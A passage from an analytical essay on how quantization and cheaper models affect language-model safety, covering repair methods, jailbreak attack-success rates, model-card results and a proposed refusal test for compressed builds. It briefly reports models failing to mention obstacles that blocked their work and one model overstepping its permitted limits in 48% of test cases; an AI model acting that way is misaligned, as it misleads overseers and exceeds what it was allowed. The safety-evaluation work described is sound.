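Mixing precisions can also slow a model down. *The Price of Precision* (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with each layer at either 16 or 8 bits. In some conditions the plain 16-bit model was the fastest version measured, although by a simple estimate a model with 20% fewer bytes should run 20% faster. Al Hakim and colleagues protect individual weights rather than whole layers, which would probably make it even harder for a chip to gain speed from the smaller weights. Protecting the key-value cache adds much less overhead. Xu and colleagues restored most of one model's refusals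 with 7% more cache memory.

### Repairing a build

Safety can be repaired after quantization without making the model larger. *Q-resafe* gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, pairs their answers, and treats the original's answer as the better one. It then trains the quantized model on these pairs with DPO, the method Zeng and colleagues used to shorten reasoning with less harm. The training updates only the weights with the highest safety scores and rounds each update to the quantized model's format.

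The table shows the results for a 4-bit build of Llama 2 7B. The last column is a general quality score out of 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | Chip time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 hours | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 hours | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 hours | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 hours | 7.3 |

Updating 60% of the weights costs $2.40 at $2 an hour. The company pays that once per build, no matter how many requests the build later answers.

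There is reason for some caution about the size of the repair. The unrepaired build's 42.2% almost equals the 42.3% for QLoRA, a method that fine-tunes a quantized model on extra examples, so the fine-tuning may have caused much of the damage. The repaired build also scored higher on quality than the original model, which scored 6.65. This suggests that the repair did more than restore lost behaviour. When the quantization examples included harmful ones, Llama's attack success rate stayed about 13 points above the original model's even after repair.

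AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so the researchers kept safety-critical weights at 16 bits instead of training the model. With answers sampled at a temperature of 0.95, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original model, 37.1% against the ordinary AWQ version and 30.6% against the version with protected weights. The protection works, but the 16-bit weights take up memory that quantizing them would have saved.

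Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, object that patches like these need extra data and give up some of the efficiency. They change what quantization aims for in the first place. Their method compares the rounded model with both the finished chat model and the base model, which has not had the chat model's later training, and minimises

loss = distance from chat model − 0.75 × distance from base model

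The first distance covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 on which the two reference models, the chat model and the base model, disagree most. Suppose that after a request for bomb-making instructions, the chat model gives "I", as in "I can't help", a probability of 90%, and the base model gives it 5%. That token would count in the second distance because the two probabilities are so different. Minimising the loss keeps the rounded model close to the chat model and pushes it away from the base model on the tokens that the later training changed most.

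The method rounds intermediate results as well as weights to 4 bits, so large providers could benefit too. Applying it to Llama 2 7B took 26 minutes on one chip, compared with 22 minutes for the closest competing method. It needs no safety examples and adds no time to later requests.

On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 before quantization. It scored 57.5 with the best rival method and 60.1 with this one, which therefore recovered about half of the loss. For Qwen2 7B, this method recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. When Wee and colleagues compared settings on the same Llama model and test, moving to a neighbouring setting sometimes changed the score by 2 points. The 0.3-point gain may therefore be noise, and the gain for Llama may be somewhat overstated. Choosing the safe option on a multiple-choice test is also different from refusing a request.

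Quantization can also restore refusals that a model lost through fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier for each layer of the original model to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. It then rounds the fine-tuned model to 8 bits while keeping activations for harmless prompts close to what they were and pushing those for harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, this cut Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 40.4% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The process took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

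All three repair studies used models with at most 13 billion weights, so their costs may not apply to the largest models. But for models of the size that most audits covered, a few dollars of chip time can restore much of the lost safety. This considerably weakens the argument from cost pressure, because a company that saves thousands of dollars a month by quantizing would hardly notice the expense. The company does first have to find out that its quantized model needs repair.

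### Training in the format that people run

A developer can also train a model at low precision, either from the start or in the later stages. The weights then adapt to the rounding, and the developer doesn't have to make a separate 4-bit copy.

The extra training can be modest. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes training a 20-billion-weight model in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. With a standard recipe, the model needed 20% more steps than in 16-bit training to reach the same quality. Steadying weights that kept jumping between neighbouring 4-bit values reduced the extra steps to 5%. In *Quartet* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model trained in MXFP4 predicted text better than one rounded to that format after training. Neither result concerns safety.

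Low-precision training doesn't protect refusals by itself. *Q-resafe* trained Llama 2 7B at 4 bits on harmless conversations. The model adapted to the rounding on ordinary text, and its quality score rose slightly, from 6.65 to 6.71, but the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9%. A developer would probably need to include safety examples in the low-precision training.

OpenAI did roughly this with its two GPT-OSS models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that most of the weights were in MXFP4 during post-training, the stage in which a model learns to reason and refuse. MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per weight, including an 8-bit scale shared by each group of 32 weights. The larger model has 117 billion weights, which would take up 234 GB at 16 bits. The released file is about 65 GB, so the model fits on one 80 GB chip.

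The table compares the two models with OpenAI's o4-mini, which the company serves itself. The first two rows are plain averages over OpenAI's categories.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult, mostly multi-turn requests | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| Safe responses to jailbreaks | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Obeys the operator when a user tries to override an instruction | 78% | 64% | 92% |
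| Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | 87% | 79% | 82% |
| Wrong answers to questions about people | 49% | 53% | 36% |

On refusals, the 4-bit models did about as well as o4-mini. This fits the ranking by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of 32 open models. Both 4-bit models were worse than o4-mini at obeying the operator over the user, and the smaller one was much worse, which matters to a company that relies on its instructions to restrict a chatbot. OpenAI attributes the models' wrong answers to their smaller size, since small models know less. The table shows that a developer can release a 4-bit model with strong refusals, but without 16-bit versions of the same models for comparison, it can't show whether the 4-bit format made the results worse.

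### Cheap models from the same developer

Developers also cut costs by releasing cheaper models, and the evidence on the safety of OpenAI's recent ones is mixed. Artificial Analysis found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

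GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside Sol, had the same weakness, so low cost probably didn't cause it. The results show that a buyer could cut the bill by 85% with little change on OpenAI's own tests. They don't show how OpenAI reduced the cost, and they can't show whether distillation or any other method is safe.

A buyer who stayed with an older model to save money could have ended up with one that oversteps its permitted limits much more often. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a test of this behavior on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The two models come from different generations, so the newer training may explain the whole difference.

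Comparing models of the same generation would show more clearly what buyers give up. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 to Sol's 59 and cost about 80% less per task. The closest safety comparison is between the two GPT-OSS models, where the smaller model did worse on every row of the table.

### Who tests the build that users receive

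Responsibility for testing is clear when a company serves its own model, but less so when a developer releases weights for others to run. In the GPT-OSS model card, OpenAI warns that other companies will make their own decisions about keeping the model safe and may need to add safeguards.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and to do well at biology and hacking, as others might, then checked how dangerous the result was. A developer could similarly test a model in the few quantized formats that people are most likely to use.

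After release, responsibility for rechecking the safety of a compressed copy could fall to the host, the uploader, or the user. Hosts and uploaders are better placed than users because they usually have both the original and the copy. Hosts also earn money from the copy, while an uploader may be a volunteer. Ferrara writes that, in practice, people treat the compressed copy as if it had passed the original's evaluation and rarely recheck it.

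Users who test a quantized model only on their own task can miss a loss of safety. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models at three precisions, using medical exam questions and harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5 7B lost the least accuracy on the exam questions, only 1.7 points on one test at 4 bits, yet it was one of two models whose refusal rates fell substantially. A hospital that tested only medical knowledge might have chosen the 4-bit version. The choice of model affected refusals even more than precision did, since rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five models.

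#### Ferrara's proposals

Ferrara proposes that every safety evaluation should state the precision and configuration of the model tested, and that developers or others should re-evaluate quantized builds. Certification tests should include long, open-ended answers in more than one language. Ferrara also warns against rules that require a particular remedy, because switching on reasoning reduced stereotyping in only some model families.

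Naming the configuration costs almost nothing, but a useful label would need more than the number format that OpenRouter's labels give. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, could link the test result to one exact file.

One of Ferrara's supporting figures looks wrong. According to the article, precision labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. In Ferrara's later paper, 16-bit models shrink to 5.24 bits per weight in one build and 1.13 in another, and dividing 16 by these gives about 3 and 14. So the range seems to describe how much the builds shrank, not how wrong their labels were. The "Q4" build, at 5.24 bits, is less compressed than its name suggests.

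The case for testing in several languages is stronger. In the study by Al Hakim and colleagues, GPTQ lowered Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe responses by only 0.1 points in English, but by 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic, so that build would have passed an English-only test. Open-ended tests seem most valuable for builds below 3 bits, where Ferrara's revised results show the clearest harm.

#### Legal duties

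Ferrara mentions the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that increasingly depend on model evaluations. Neither law clearly requires anyone to test a compressed copy of a model.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours training gpt-oss-120b. Quantizing a finished model takes hours, so a host or uploader would fall far below that threshold.

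SB 53 requires developers that train the largest models to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It is arguable whether rounding a model's weights to 4 bits counts as a substantial modification. Either way, the requirement doesn't seem to apply to a host that only compresses someone else's model.

### The cost of testing every build

A compressed copy needs a much narrower safety evaluation than the original model, because the original's results already exist and testers only need to check what changed. Running a full evaluation on every build would be impractical, since one popular open model may have dozens of compressed copies and a full evaluation can involve experts, long agent tasks and months of work.

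*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* compares each build with its original on the same prompts, and a host could adapt the idea:

1. Choose 400 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that look harmful, with some of each in other languages. Include jailbreaks that the original sometimes answers, so that its refusal rate can move both ways.
2. Run both versions at temperature 0, with the same software and chat template.
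3. Have a judge model label every answer, and check about 100 labels by hand.
4. Count the prompts on which the label changed, separately for each direction.

Suppose a build changes the model's response to 40 of the 400 harmful prompts, 28 from refusing to complying and 12 the other way, so the refusal rate falls by 4 points. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the build is worth a closer look. When about a tenth of the labels change, the test would usually detect a fall of 4 to 5 points. It would often miss the average fall of 3.6 points that Abbas and colleagues measured, but it should detect damage as large as that in Kadadekar's worst builds.

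The comparison is cheap to run. If each answer takes 500 tokens, the two versions write 600,000 tokens between them, which costs 54 cents at the 90 cents per million that one provider charged for Llama 3 70B. The judge reads those answers plus the prompts and its instructions, perhaps 960,000 tokens in all, which would cost about $10 using GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens. An hour or two of someone's time to check the labels could easily cost more than the computing.

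A host that tests 20 unchanged builds this way should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. It can repeat the test on new prompts for any build that fails, as Kaya did with Qwen3-4B.

The test covers only refusals, so it gives little information about stereotyping, calibration or how a model behaves as an agent. A set of 400 prompts can also easily miss a rare but catastrophic answer. A company that uses a model for something dangerous would need to do more than run this test.

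The cost of testing is a weak objection for a host with paying customers. It is a stronger one for a volunteer who uploads 20 builds of each of 500 models, because 10,000 tests at $10 each would cost $100,000. But most of those builds probably have few users, and 8-bit quantization rarely makes a model refuse much less often. The developer or the site that distributes the files could test the most downloaded 4-bit builds once and publish the results.
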